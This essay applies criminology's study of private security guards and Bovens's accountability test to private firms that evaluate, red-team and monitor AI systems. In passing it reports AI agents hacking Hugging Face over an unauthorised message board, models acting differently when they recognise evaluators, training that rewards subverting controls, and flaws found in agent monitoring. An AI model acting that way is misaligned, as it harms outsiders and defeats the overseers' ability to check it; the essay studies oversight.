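# Accountability gaps when private firms police AI systems

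## Plural policing and the private firms that watch AI

AI companies, their customers and governments rely on private bodies to check AI systems. Some of these bodies test models for dangerous abilities before release. Others audit companies' safety practices, monitor AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) while they run, or act against people who misuse a service. Private security guards do comparable work in shopping centres, stadiums and housing estates, where they keep order for a paying client among people who did not hire them. Criminologists have studied guards since the 1970s, and several governments have tried to regulate them. That research and regulation provide a vocabulary and a track record for examining who holds the private checkers of AI to account, meaning who can make them explain their conduct and impose consequences if the explanation is poor.

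Outside checks on the largest AI companies grew quickly in the autumn of 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups for a similar pilot: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Public discussion of AI oversight also used the word "policing", which criminologists use with some care. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" when its leaders signed a White House accord in September. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, wrote of evaluators and the companies "they would be policing".

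### Policing as an activity

Policing is organised activity, by anyone, to keep order or prevent harm by watching, investigating and sanctioning. The police are one institution that does this work, and English speakers tend to confuse the two. Shearing (2007), in *Policing our future*, attributes this confusion to the success of London's police force. He argues that, over about two centuries, "to police" stopped meaning the governing of security in general and came to mean what police officers do. Private policing is older than the state police. Shipping companies set up the Thames River Police in 1798, and their experiment inspired the state force that followed in 1829, as Stenning and Shearing (2015) recount in *Privatisation, Pluralisation and the Globalisation of Policing*.

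Stenning and Shearing take their definition from the criminologist Adam Crawford and his colleagues, who describe policing as "intentional action involving the conscious exercise of power or authority" with the aim of enforcing rules, promoting order or assuring people that they are safe. They like it partly because it doesn't mention the state, the police, crime or law, or tie policing to a particular territory. The definition also includes power as well as authority, so a landlord who has the means to keep someone out can be policing without holding public office.

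In *The New Structure of Policing*, a study for the US Department of Justice, Bayley and Shearing (2001) define policing more narrowly. They exclude informal discipline, such as upbringing and peer pressure, and include only deliberate attempts to regulate physical security through the actual or potential use of force. They knew that technology had created new insecurities around information and computing, but set these aside because people chiefly want physical safety from the police. An AI evaluator's work would be hard to count as policing under this definition, though it would fit Crawford's fairly easily.

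Plural policing means that several kinds of public and private body authorise and carry out policing at the same time. In *Plural Policing and the Challenge of Democratic Accountability*, Lister and Jones (2016) describe a mixture of police officers, some 13,500 civilian support officers with fewer powers, council wardens, residents' patrols and private guards in England and Wales. Private security firms there employ significantly more people than the public forces do, although Lister and Jones urge caution about all such figures. Bayley and Shearing think "privatisation" is a poor name for the change. Public bodies are still involved when a council decides what protection to hire from a security firm, or when a police force rents out its officers to do the work.

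Their remedy was to ask two questions where people had usually asked one: who orders the policing, and who carries it out? Those who order it, and usually pay for it, are the *auspices* of policing, and those who carry it out are the *providers*. In a shopping centre, for example, the company that owns the centre is the auspice, because it decides that it wants protection and what it wants protection from. The security firm that recruits the guard and sends him to the site is the provider. If the owner employed the guard directly, it would be both.

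The split matters because the guard enforces the owner's idea of order. He may turn people away for bare feet, bad language or a skateboard, even if these are legal. Bayley and Shearing use gates as a metaphor for this style of control. Private security regulates who comes in and removes people on signs that they might cause trouble, where a public officer would need legal grounds. A mall owner can banish someone by telling him to leave, while a state can do so only by locking him up after a court has found that he broke the law. Punishment plays little part, since the owner wants to reduce losses and has little interest in vindicating the law.

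Either role can be public or private, which gives four pairings. All four have counterparts in the checking of AI.

| Who orders it | Who carries it out | In places | In AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public body | Public body | A city runs its own police force | A government institute tests models for its own government |
| Public body | Private body | Municipalities in Montreal hire private patrols | The European AI Office contracts METR to help with methods for assessing loss of control over AI |
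| Private body | Public body | A stadium hires off-duty police officers | An AI company invites a state safety institute to assess a model |
| Private body | Private body | A mall owner hires a security firm | OpenAI brings in Apollo Research |

Most of the arrangements that follow belong in the bottom row. Lister and Jones single out that pairing of buyer and seller as especially hard to make responsive to the wider public, because neither is a public body.

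Criminologists also use the term *node* for any body equipped to steer events in a security network. In *A nodal perspective of governance*, Holley and Shearing list the four elements of a node: mentalities (how it thinks about the outcome it wants), technologies (its methods), resources, and institutions (the structure that brings the other three together). METR is a node because it has a theory of how AI agents might cause harm, a set of tests, donors' money and a staff. A mall owner also has all four elements. Nodes can order policing, carry it out or both, and a weak node can gain influence by enlisting a stronger one, as an evaluator does when its findings reach a regulator. States are nodes too, though scholars dispute whether a state should count as just one among many.

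### The private bodies that check AI

A *private AI monitor* is a firm or nonprofit outside the state that watches, tests or audits AI systems and their use, or enforces rules on them. These monitors work in roughly four trades, which overlap considerably.

Evaluators and red-teamers are the best known of the private groups that watch AI. An evaluator measures what a model can do and how it tends to behave. A red-teamer attacks a system with permission to find its weaknesses. METR does both, and it examines the companies' own procedures more and more as well as their models. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and has red-teamed the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. Its money comes mainly from philanthropic funds and individual donors, with a small part from the European AI Office. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies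 and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones, but it does use large amounts of free access to the companies' models.

These evaluators used to do most of their work just before a model's release, but many now think that is too late. Apollo Research points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a model may do harm inside the company long before its public release, for instance by interfering with its successor's training. Many risks also depend on the controls around a model, which a test of the model alone will miss. Apollo's example is an OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, earlier in 2026. The problem arose much earlier in development than outsiders normally tested, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it.

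That argument motivates the effort to put evaluators inside companies. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an agreement under which six Apollo staff will spend four months within OpenAI. They will examine whether training rewards a model for subverting its controls, whether tests can elicit such behaviour, whether it occurs in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

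Auditors examine what a client hires them to examine, which is usually more than the model. Clients pay Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, to evaluate the AI systems they choose. The firm's head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many existing evaluations measure only performance and ignore, for example, how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. He may well be right, though his employer also sells evaluations. Accenture, a consulting firm, is also working with Anthropic as an evaluator.

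A certifier goes further than an auditor by issuing a statement that other people can rely on without seeing the evidence. That requires an agreed standard, but Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that none exists for a rigorous audit of the most powerful models, so there is currently little to certify a frontier model's safety against.

Runtime monitoring firms supply tools that monitor AI systems in use. Apollo Research is also one of these firms, marketing a monitoring product called Watcher alongside its evaluations. A runtime monitor typically checks an agent's actions as they happen and raises an alarm or blocks an action that breaks a rule. The natural customer is whoever runs the agents. The tool acts on the agents directly and on the people who instruct them indirectly, because it can also monitor the instructions those people give.

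Trust-and-safety vendors are contractors that detect and act on abuse of an online or AI service for the company running it. They may review flagged conversations, look for fraud or recommend that the company close an account. HackerOne, a related business, runs programmes, paid for by its clients, in which outside researchers look for flaws in the clients' products. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) summarises a 2024 workshop at which HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, credited such programmes with making AI models safer and reducing legal risk for participants. HackerOne's researchers act on the client's system, whereas vendors that review accounts act on the client's users. Of all the private monitors, account reviewers most resemble mall security guards, because closing an account excludes a user from the service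 much as a guard removes a visitor from the mall.

These trades do not correspond to the older categories used in auditing. In a first-party check, an organisation checks itself. In a second-party check, the checker has a stake in the dealings under review, as when a customer tests a supplier's product, or a contractor tests a product for the company that made it. A third-party checker has no such stake. Rumman Chowdhury, then head of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, was describing first-party checks when she complained at the same workshop that AI companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

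People in the AI industry use "third party" loosely, often for anyone who is not an employee. OpenAI recruited the testers in its Red Teaming Network from outside the company, but they tested its product at its request, which an accountant would call second-party work. Evaluators have begun to set a stricter standard. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, rules out evaluators that an AI company owns or governs, or that do other significant business with one. It also rules out payment that depends on the findings, but not other payment.

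### Three cases for the word "policing"

A lab that monitors its own agents is the easiest case. Suppose its software monitors what the agents do on company machines, flags rule breaches and can halt an agent in the middle of a task. This meets Crawford's definition of policing because it is an intentional use of power to enforce rules and keep people safe. Stenning and Shearing would class it as in-house security, like a retailer's team that looks for shoplifters and staff who steal. The target is unusual because the lab owns the agent and nobody can punish it in the ordinary sense. But private policing was never mainly about punishment, and halting an agent is much like turning a visitor back at the gate.

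METR's Frontier Risk Report, from May 2026, is harder to classify. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) and review unpublished evidence about how well the companies control their agents. METR also surveyed 349 technical staff about how they use AI tools at work. It then grouped six findings under means, motive and opportunity, terms taken from criminal investigation. Each company received a private report and could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over the public version.

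METR watched and investigated, and its only sanction was publishing a report. This is more accurately called inspection than policing unless someone with the power to respond, such as a regulator, a large customer or the company's own board, reads the report and acts on it.

An insurer that refuses to cover an AI company until an auditor approves the company's safeguards may never look at a model itself. The insurer orders the check, the auditor carries it out, and the threat of going without cover is the sanction. Bayley and Shearing described something similar outside AI. They wrote that governments that required providers of certain public services to carry insurance created "security monitors" who could give businesses a financial reason to improve. That example depends largely on government compulsion. A company that can operate legally and comfortably without insurance can ignore the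 insurer's conditions, so the certificate is only a term in a price negotiation. Where cover is compulsory, or where customers and lenders insist on it, the insurer can restrict the company's business, and "policing" describes its role better than one might expect, given that it does no watching itself.

### Where the comparison with guards fails

Guards are backed by the owner's property rights. A mall guard who tells someone to leave can ultimately have that person removed, and Bayley and Shearing include this potential force in their definition. AI evaluators usually have no comparable power. They cannot enter a lab uninvited, seize a model or stop a release, and the company they are examining sets the terms of their access.

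Those terms can be narrow. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo's staff work under rules that limit their access, though OpenAI agreed that they may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. Apollo regards this as essential, and it would help readers judge how much to trust a clean report. Even good access may change nothing if the findings carry little weight in the company's decisions. Apollo Research concedes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the exercise "may not amount to much" in that case.

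Another difference is that a guard protects the client by watching other people, while an evaluator inside a lab watches the client. Lister and Jones repeat the old observation that the client defines a guard's mandate, and critics of private security worry mainly about how this affects outsiders. When the client defines an evaluator's mandate, the company under inspection helps decide what the evaluator looks at. This conflict of interest is therefore central to the job, even for a nonprofit that takes no fee, because it still needs the company's permission and its computers.

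Auditing an AI company also requires cooperation from its staff, whereas a guard can watch a corridor without the cooperation of the people in it. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he had audited around 30 AI companies, said that auditors mainly need to talk to staff, and that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them none.

Much of what evaluators now do resembles inspecting a police force more than patrolling. When METR attacked Anthropic's agent monitoring, it was testing Anthropic's own policing. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which staff of Transluce, a nonprofit lab, will review how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (a model's gaming of the measure that its trainers reward). In both cases the developer watches its own models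 and an outsider checks how well it does so. This matters for accountability because a good inspectorate can report that a police force is failing and still have no power to make it improve.

A uniformed guard deters trouble by being visible, but an evaluator whom the model recognises may get a misleading result, because a model that behaves well for an evaluator may not do so at other times. Transluce reported in August 2026 that leading models behave differently depending on whom they believe they are talking to, though the effects were small on average. They tended to answer AI company staff more cautiously. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that this is no longer visible in newer ones.

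The comparison does hold in three respects: those who order checks are separate from those who carry them out, the client influences the rules, and control works by exclusion. It holds best for runtime monitors and trust-and-safety vendors, which can block an action or help to shut out a user, and worst for nonprofits that write reports.

### Who has a stake

Four groups have an interest in how private monitors behave. The first is the client, which orders or allows the check and wants to avoid losses, satisfy its own customers and perhaps reassure a government. In a shopping centre the client is the owner, while in AI it may be the company that built the model, a business that uses it or, in the insurance case, an insurer.

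The people and companies that a private monitor polices want fair treatment and a way to contest mistakes. At a mall, they are shoppers, especially teenagers. In AI, who is policed depends on the type of firm. A trust-and-safety vendor polices users, a runtime monitor polices agents and the employees who direct them, and an evaluator inside a lab polices the lab, which is also its client. The lab can complain to the evaluator and decline to renew the arrangement, but a user who loses an account has no such leverage and may not know that a contractor was involved.

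Private policing of AI should protect the public, but the public is seldom a party to the contract. Lister and Jones argue that when guards are hired privately, people who do not pay for the policing may suffer from it and have no forum in which to say so. The staff of Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI tested and watched its agents before one of them broke in.

Finally, the evaluators, red-teamers and reviewers of flagged content who do the checking need enough protection to report what they find. Deb Raji, a researcher who has audited AI systems, told the 2024 workshop that auditors lacked protection against retaliation. Harley Geiger, who coordinates the Hacking Policy Council, added that existing law covered tests of software security but left researchers exposed to liability when they probed for bias, discrimination or harmful output. Outside testers could therefore face legal trouble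 for finding the faults that the people affected would most want to know about.

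## What accountability requires and where it breaks down

People with a stake in a monitor's work don't necessarily have the means to question it. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) offers a fairly exact test of who does. Bovens devised it to check systematically whether the European Union had the accountability deficits its critics complained of. He thought the word "accountability" was itself part of the trouble. It had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" because people used it for almost anything good about a government.

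### Bovens's test

Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. If one of these parts is missing, he doesn't call the relationship accountability, however open or well-meaning the actor is.

The actor can be a person or an organisation. It is often hard to say which, because many people contribute to a decision. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can hold to account the whole organisation, the person at the top, any member, or each individual for their own part. Bovens thinks individual accountability is morally the most adequate, and gives the example of a medical tribunal that works out how far one doctor fell short. Courts often deal with the organisation instead, so they don't have to establish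 who inside it did what. When an AI evaluation fails, the people who contributed may work for several companies. The tester may have run too few tests, the tester's employer may have allowed too little time, and the developer may have withheld the version of the model that mattered.

The forum is a specific person or body, such as a minister, a journalist, a court or an audit office. It doesn't have to be the actor's employer or client. Courts judge officials they didn't appoint, and professional associations discipline members they don't employ. An evaluator working under a private contract with a developer can therefore still be accountable to outsiders, though the contract doesn't create that accountability.

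The duty to explain can be formal, as when a supervisory agency demands a regular report. Bovens says it can also be informal, as with a press conference, or self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit. But he requires that the actor feel obliged to come forward, not merely free to give whatever account it likes. AI evaluators are a borderline case because they publish much of their work by choice. A public promise to report probably meets this requirement if the evaluator would face consequences for breaking it.

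An explanation has to include reasons. An evaluator that lists the 400 tests it ran has given information, but to justify its conduct it must also explain why it stopped at 400. The forum it answers to must then be able to question whether the information is adequate and the conduct acceptable, and to reach a verdict.

Scholars disagree about the last part of the test, whether the actor must face possible consequences. Some would say reporting, debate and judgement are enough. Bovens disagrees, because without possible consequences the actor is only supplying information without commitment. The consequences need not follow, and he avoids the word "sanction" because it sounds too legal. Ombudsmen in many countries can't punish anyone, yet they often secure redress. Bad publicity is also a consequence. Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner accused of nepotism, lost her public standing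 as well as facing two courts.

Someone other than the forum may impose the consequences. An audit office, for example, can expose waste but not stop it; parliament then presses the minister, who presses the agency. Similarly, a journalist could expose a careless AI evaluation and a large customer could then cancel its contract with the evaluator, but the journalist would first have to find out about the evaluation.

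Bovens distinguishes at least five types of forum, which are political, legal, administrative, professional and social. AI evaluators most obviously lack a professional forum. Doctors have binding codes and tribunals that enforce them, while the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter offers the beginnings of a code but no tribunal. Social forums, such as interest groups and public panels, are the weakest of the five. Bovens doubts that many of them provide full accountability, because they often can't pass judgement or impose consequences.

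### Transparency, responsibility, liability and trust

An evaluator is accountable when a particular body can ask why it left out a test and penalize it for a poor answer. People most often confuse accountability with transparency, which an evaluator can achieve by posting its methods online. Bovens treats open information as a precondition for accountability, since the body needs information to ask good questions.

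Responsibility concerns who had a task, or who deserves the blame when it goes wrong. A tester can be responsible for missing a flaw, and feel wretched about it, without being held accountable if no one asks what happened. English is unusual in having separate words for the two ideas, and Bovens notes that French, German, Dutch and Japanese have no exact equivalent of "accountability".

Liability is legal exposure to a penalty or a claim for compensation. It overlaps with accountability because courts are forums. Bovens considers legal accountability the least ambiguous type, since courts work from detailed standards. But a company can settle a claim without explaining anything, and it can lose its reputation before a parliamentary committee without being legally liable.

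Trust is a willingness to rely on someone without checking. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, describes independence as crucial to public trust in the results of AI evaluations. Independence gives people a reason to believe an evaluator, but no power to make the evaluator defend its work.

Bovens also distinguishes accountability from consultation and control, which governments often offer in its place. Consultation happens before a decision, while accountability concerns what the actor has already done. Still, people who expect to answer for their conduct often change it in advance. Control covers any way of directing behaviour, including orders and payments. A runtime monitor that blocks an AI agent's action controls the agent, but it doesn't provide accountability because no one has to explain what happened to anyone else.

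In a later article, Bovens adds that studying accountability in this narrow sense means studying how the arrangement operates, not how well the agency behaves. The distinction is useful for AI, where several evaluators have good reputations, because an evaluator can do excellent work even under an arrangement that would never have detected bad work.

### The channels for private police

The criminologist Philip Stenning has spent much of his career disputing the common criticism that private police answer to nobody. In *Powers and Accountability of Private Police* (2000), he argues that people underrate both the coercive power of private police and the variety of ways to hold them to account, and exaggerate how accountable the public police are. His *Accountability for Private Policing* (2001) reviews the ways to hold private police to account.

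Criminal law applies to security guards as it does to anyone else, so a guard who beats a shoplifter can go to prison. It applies less often to the failures of AI evaluators, who typically fail by overlooking something. Fraud is a crime, but an honest mistake in choosing tests would rarely be one.

Civil suits against private police have been common and often successful in many jurisdictions, although Stenning concedes that they aren't always easy to sustain. They matter here because people can sue without having hired the guard.

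Most jurisdictions in North America and Europe have some state regulation of private policing, but how much it covers varies widely. Some governments, at one time including Britain's, encouraged the industry to regulate itself instead. Self-regulation usually has similar aims to state regulation and often uses similar methods. AI evaluators have so far relied mostly on self-regulation, though legislators have begun to write audit laws.

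Labour law is a less obvious channel. Collective bargaining, grievance procedures and arbitration let workers and unions challenge how a company polices its workplace. If an employer used a monitoring tool to discipline the staff who direct its AI agents, those staff could use the same procedures, but the procedures would not help anyone outside the company.

Stenning relies on the market to hold guards accountable to the general public, since customers who dislike aggressive guards can take their business elsewhere. Lister and Jones argue that contracts also give clients control. A client can specify exactly what it expects from a security firm, drop a firm that performs badly and have a rude guard sacked, whereas a police force needs a long legal process to dismiss an officer for anything short of fairly serious misconduct. They therefore think the popular contrast between accountable police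 and unaccountable guards is overstated.

They are nevertheless much less satisfied than Stenning. They find that contracts tend to cover costs and outputs but leave out deeper questions about priorities and styles of policing. England and Wales have a formal complaints system for the police but nothing comparable for most private policing. They also cite evidence that people rarely complain to outside bodies about private security staff, even when they have strong grounds.

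eCampusOntario's textbook *Ethics of Private Policing* lists the Criminal Code, the market, insurers' restrictions and minimal licensing as the only limits on Canada's private police. It concludes that they need more accountability to match the public police. One of its sources, McLeod, describes the private entrepreneur's greatest responsibility as meeting the payroll every two weeks.

Identifying the forum in each channel resolves much of this disagreement. Under a contract, the forum is the client. In labour law it is mainly the employer, the union or an arbitrator, and in the market it is whoever buys the service or shops at the mall. Only criminal law, civil suits and state regulation are reliably available to a person who has no dealings with either company. Stenning is right that private police face many channels, but outsiders can use only a few of them, as his critics argue.

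### Informal accountability in Cape Town

Some criminologists think that most of what holds private security accountable lies outside formal legal channels. In a 2020 article based on empirical research into policing partnerships, Berg and Shearing argue that market forces are one part of a layered system of formal and informal accountabilities. Most of these, they find, are "bottom-up and relational" and owe little to legislation. The guards, police and city officials who work together can each ask the others to explain their actions. Berg and Shearing call this accountability horizontal or circular, because it runs between bodies of roughly equal standing, with none at the top. They call this kind of security system *polycentric*.

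*Polycentric Security Governance and Sustainable Development in the Global South* (2020) draws on research in six districts of Cape Town to describe how polycentric security governance can work. A district is set up only if most businesses in it agree. The businesses then pay an additional municipal charge to a non-profit company, which usually hires a private security firm. The firm's guards patrol public streets alongside the national police, city enforcement officers and neighbourhood watch groups. Private security in South Africa outnumbers the police and the armed forces combined by about three to one.

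At first the districts served the businesses that paid. Berg and Shearing report that many later moved from gates and exclusion towards social development, and that some began helping outside their own boundaries. They attribute this to what the districts needed from others. The guards lacked the police's authority to use force, so the districts had to win and keep the police's confidence, partly by supporting police work elsewhere. The districts also wanted the public to visit and spend money, and heavy-handed guards would have put people off. City politicians added some pressure.

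Berg had already reached a similar conclusion in her doctoral thesis, *Polycentric security governance* (2015), for which she analysed documents and interviewed and observed people in improvement districts in Cape Town and Johannesburg. She mainly found that a polycentric system serves the public interest only if public, peer and political expectations, among other things, push it that way. She also found that the bodies involved could undermine accountability as well as strengthen it.

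The Cape Town districts are good evidence that informal accountability can work, but weaker evidence of how often it does. Berg and Shearing chose them as examples of a well-functioning arrangement, and say that South African partnerships often turn out quite differently. Private guards outside the districts tend to be more confrontational, and only areas that can afford the charge can have a district.

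AI evaluators have some of the same relationships. They work together on investigations, sign common standards and read each other's reports, so peers would probably criticise a careless evaluator. But while the Cape Town guards needed the police, a public body with a wider mandate than their own, evaluators mainly need access to models, which developers control. Their working relationships may therefore draw them towards developers' interests as easily as towards the public's. A shopping district also depends on its visitors, whereas neither evaluators nor developers depend on the goodwill of everyone a model might harm.

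### A missed capability

An invented case shows how these channels would work together. A developer pays an evaluator a fixed fee to find out whether a new model can break into computer systems. The evaluator tests the model for two weeks without the software tools that the developer later adds, and reports no dangerous ability. The developer releases the model. Three months later a criminal uses it to break into a dental clinic's records and publishes the patients' files. The clinic has never bought anything from either company. The evaluator's contract keeps its report confidential and lets the developer recover no more than the fee.

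The table takes the evaluator as the actor and asks who could hold it to account for the missed capability.

| Group | In this case | Forum | What it can learn | What it can impose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The client | The developer's management | Meetings under the contract, then a court or arbitrator | The full report, the test records and the evaluator's reasons | A repeat of the work, loss of future business, a claim up to the fee |
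| Those under inspection | The developer's engineers who built the model | Their own managers, and a chance to comment on the draft if the contract gives one | The findings about their model | Corrections to the report |
| The public | The clinic and its patients | A civil court, if it accepts that the evaluator owed them care; otherwise the press | What the companies choose to publish, and more if a court orders disclosure | Damages if they win; bad publicity |
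| The checkers | The evaluator's own testers | A grievance procedure, a union or an employment tribunal | What they saw themselves, and their employer's reasons for how it treated them | Remedies for their own treatment at work, and nothing for the clinic |

The client can get an explanation, ask follow-up questions and withhold its business, which is everything that Bovens requires. But it may not want to do any of this, because a public quarrel would draw attention to its release of the model.

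A shopper whom a guard wrongly throws out has an obvious reason to complain. The engineers had no reason to contest the evaluator's mistake while it could still have been corrected, because it cleared their model. When an error favours the people being evaluated, no one inside the arrangement complains.

The testers probably know the most about what went wrong, but the forums open to them deal with how the employer treated them, not how it treated the clinic. If they take the test records to a newspaper, they risk breaching the confidentiality terms.

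That leaves the clinic, which suffered the harm and starts with the least information. It may not even know that an evaluator was involved. It would most naturally bring its claim against the developer, which might then pass part of the claim on to the evaluator. If so, the evaluator would have to explain itself to the developer's lawyers, and the clinic might learn very little.

### The gap argument

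Lister and Jones's complaint about people who don't pay for private policing, and have nowhere to object to it, can be made into a general argument about AI monitors:

1. The choices of these firms expose other people to risk.
2. The firms owe an account to the people whom they expose.
3. The existing forums serve the client.
4. So there is an accountability gap: some people have no forum that can obtain the account and impose consequences.

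As written, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a forum can serve both the client and other people. A civil court, for example, can hear the developer's claim for a refund and the clinic's claim for damages. The conclusion follows only if the third premise means that no forum open to outsiders can make the monitor explain itself and face consequences, which is a stronger and more doubtful claim.

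Defenders of the evaluators would dispute the first premise, arguing that the danger comes from the developer because an evaluator neither builds nor releases models. This objection is fair if the developer would have released the model regardless of the report. But if a clean report led to the decision to release, the evaluator's choice of tests helped cause it. Market discipline and concern for reputation may make evaluators more careful, which reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. The premise is easier to defend for runtime monitors, since an agent can do damage as soon as its monitor fails to stop it.

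AI agents under development have already harmed outsiders. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents coordinated a hack over several days through an unauthorised message board. These were the developer's own agents, so the case illustrates the risk to outsiders but doesn't show that a hired evaluator was at fault.

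The second premise is too broad. Every driver exposes pedestrians to risk, but nobody expects a driver who has hit no one to account to all of them for it. It is more plausible that a firm owes an account to people it has harmed through carelessness or exposes to serious danger without their agreement. Negligence law comes close to the first half. The second half is a moral claim about who deserves an explanation, and customer pressure could not show it to be false. Voluntary publication could meet part of the obligation by giving people an explanation, but it would not give them the right to question it.

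The evaluator may be accountable only to the developer, which is in turn accountable to everyone else. Bovens describes a similar chain in parliamentary systems, where civil servants answer to a minister, the minister to parliament and parliament to the voters. That chain works because voters can remove the government, but a developer's chain may end with its shareholders. The problem of many hands can also arise between the two firms, since the developer can point to the evaluator's clean report while the evaluator points to the limits that the developer set.

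Most of the dispute concerns the third premise. Stenning's market argument works for shoppers, who can leave a mall if they dislike its guards, but the dental clinic isn't a customer and has no business to withdraw. Large buyers of AI might still give the clinic some protection by insisting on rigorous evaluations, since a bank that uses a dangerous model also suffers. But buyers would pay for protection against the harms they expect to bear themselves, which may not include harms to the clinic. A developer that chooses and pays its evaluator may also prefer a lenient one.

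Reputation is a more serious answer, especially for a nonprofit evaluator with little to offer except its credibility. Bovens accepts reputational damage as a consequence, so an evaluator that fears it is under some constraint. But a mistake damages the evaluator's reputation only if someone discovers it and traces it to the evaluator. In the invented case the report is confidential, so mistakes may never come to light.

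Voluntary publication appears to have some effect on whether firms fix safety flaws. In October 2026, Rein and Kaufman's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* reported weaknesses that outside researchers had found in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. OpenAI has since said that it patched those affecting its production safeguards, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026). The reported fixes came from a pilot exercise, not a court order. How much publication contributed is hard to say, because OpenAI's staff also received a private report and METR had not evaluated the claim that the flaws were fixed.

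Investigators need the company's permission to publish findings of this kind. METR's investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises for their inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. They stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. This statement helps readers considerably, but it also shows that the company under investigation could make redactions. Hugging Face could read the result but had no power under the arrangement to order a further inquiry.

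One could make publication compulsory, but NTIA warns that pressure on firms to open themselves to outside scrutiny may discourage rigorous self-examination. One trade group it consulted predicted that internal assessments would become less thorough and find fewer problems. This warning is about companies' self-assessments and applies less clearly to outside evaluators, whose findings the company doesn't write.

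Another reply to the third premise is to question its standard of comparison. In *Publics of policing*, Cooper-Knock, Berg and Diphoorn argue that state police have never served "the public" as a whole but, like every other policing body, create and serve a more limited public of their own. If they are right, handing AI monitoring to a government agency wouldn't guarantee the clinic a hearing. This is a useful warning against assuming that public bodies are accountable because they are public. But the clinic still needs somewhere to take its complaint, and a poor record of public accountability is a weak reason for accepting less of it from private firms.

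Negligence law is the hardest objection to answer because it lets outsiders sue the evaluator. A court can order the evaluator to produce its test records, make its staff testify, judge their work and award damages. The limit in the evaluator's contract wouldn't ordinarily bind the clinic, which never signed it. To win, the clinic would have to show that the evaluator owed it a duty of care, that the testing fell below a reasonable standard and that this caused the loss.

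The duty of care is the main obstacle. In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), the owners of a lost cargo sued a ship classification society, a private body that inspects vessels for their owners. Its surveyor had let a damaged ship sail after temporary repairs, and the ship sank. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the society owed the cargo owners no duty of care. An AI evaluator is in a similar position, since the system's owner arranges the inspection and a third party bears the loss. American law can be more favorable to victims of physical harm. Under a rule in the Second Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of US case law, a firm that carelessly performs a safety task for a client may be liable to a third person if the client relied on its work. The clinic would struggle to use that rule because leaked records are not a physical injury.

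Causation would also be hard to prove, because the evaluator could argue that the developer would have released the model anyway, or that the criminal would have used another one. Without an agreed standard for testing advanced models, the clinic's lawyers would struggle to prove that testing for two weeks without the added tools was unreasonable.

Wider liability would change what evaluators are willing to say. NTIA notes that financial auditors can be liable for false assurance, and reports one commenter's view that AI audits should therefore stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. Answers to such questions are easier to defend in court, but the questions may miss a new danger. An evaluator that feared lawsuits might confirm that a developer had followed its own written procedure but decline to say whether the model was safe.

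A negligence claim for damages also has to wait until someone has suffered a loss. The third premise is therefore too strong for the period after an accident, when a court may hear the clinic's case and might find in its favour. It is much more accurate for the three months before the break-in, when the clinic could not have made either company disclose what it had tested.

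## What licensing did in the private security industry

Unlike a court hearing a negligence claim, a licensing authority can refuse permission to work before anyone is harmed, and can withdraw it later without waiting for a victim to sue. Governments have licensed private guards for decades, so the record is fairly long. Researchers know much more about how licensing affects entry to the trade than about how it affects the way guards treat people.

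### Four forms of permission

Registration, at its simplest, is a list of names. The list may include only an address and the owners' names for each firm, but it at least lets a regulator know whom to inspect. Certification is a statement that a worker, firm or product meets a published standard. A firm without a certificate can still trade, although some customers may refuse to hire it.

Strictly speaking, accreditation is a check on the certifiers. In Britain, the national accreditation body, UKAS, assesses whether the companies that certify security firms are competent and impartial. People also use the word loosely for any seal of approval.

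Licensing makes it illegal to do a job without permission, which an authority can refuse or withdraw. The Institute for Justice (2018), an American law firm that campaigns against much licensing, defines an occupational licence as "government permission to work for pay".

| Form | Who is checked | What the check covers | Who can remove whom | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Worker or firm | Identity, address, ownership | The keeper of the list strikes off a worker or firm | Stops the work only where the law makes registration compulsory |
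| Certification | Worker, firm or product | Performance against a published standard | The certifier withdraws its certificate | The holder loses a selling point but may carry on |
| Accreditation | The certifier | Competence and impartiality as an assessor | The accreditation body drops the certifier | The certifier's certificates lose credibility |
| Licensing | Worker, firm or both | Whatever the law requires, often a criminal record and training | The licensing authority revokes the licence | Carrying on becomes an offence |

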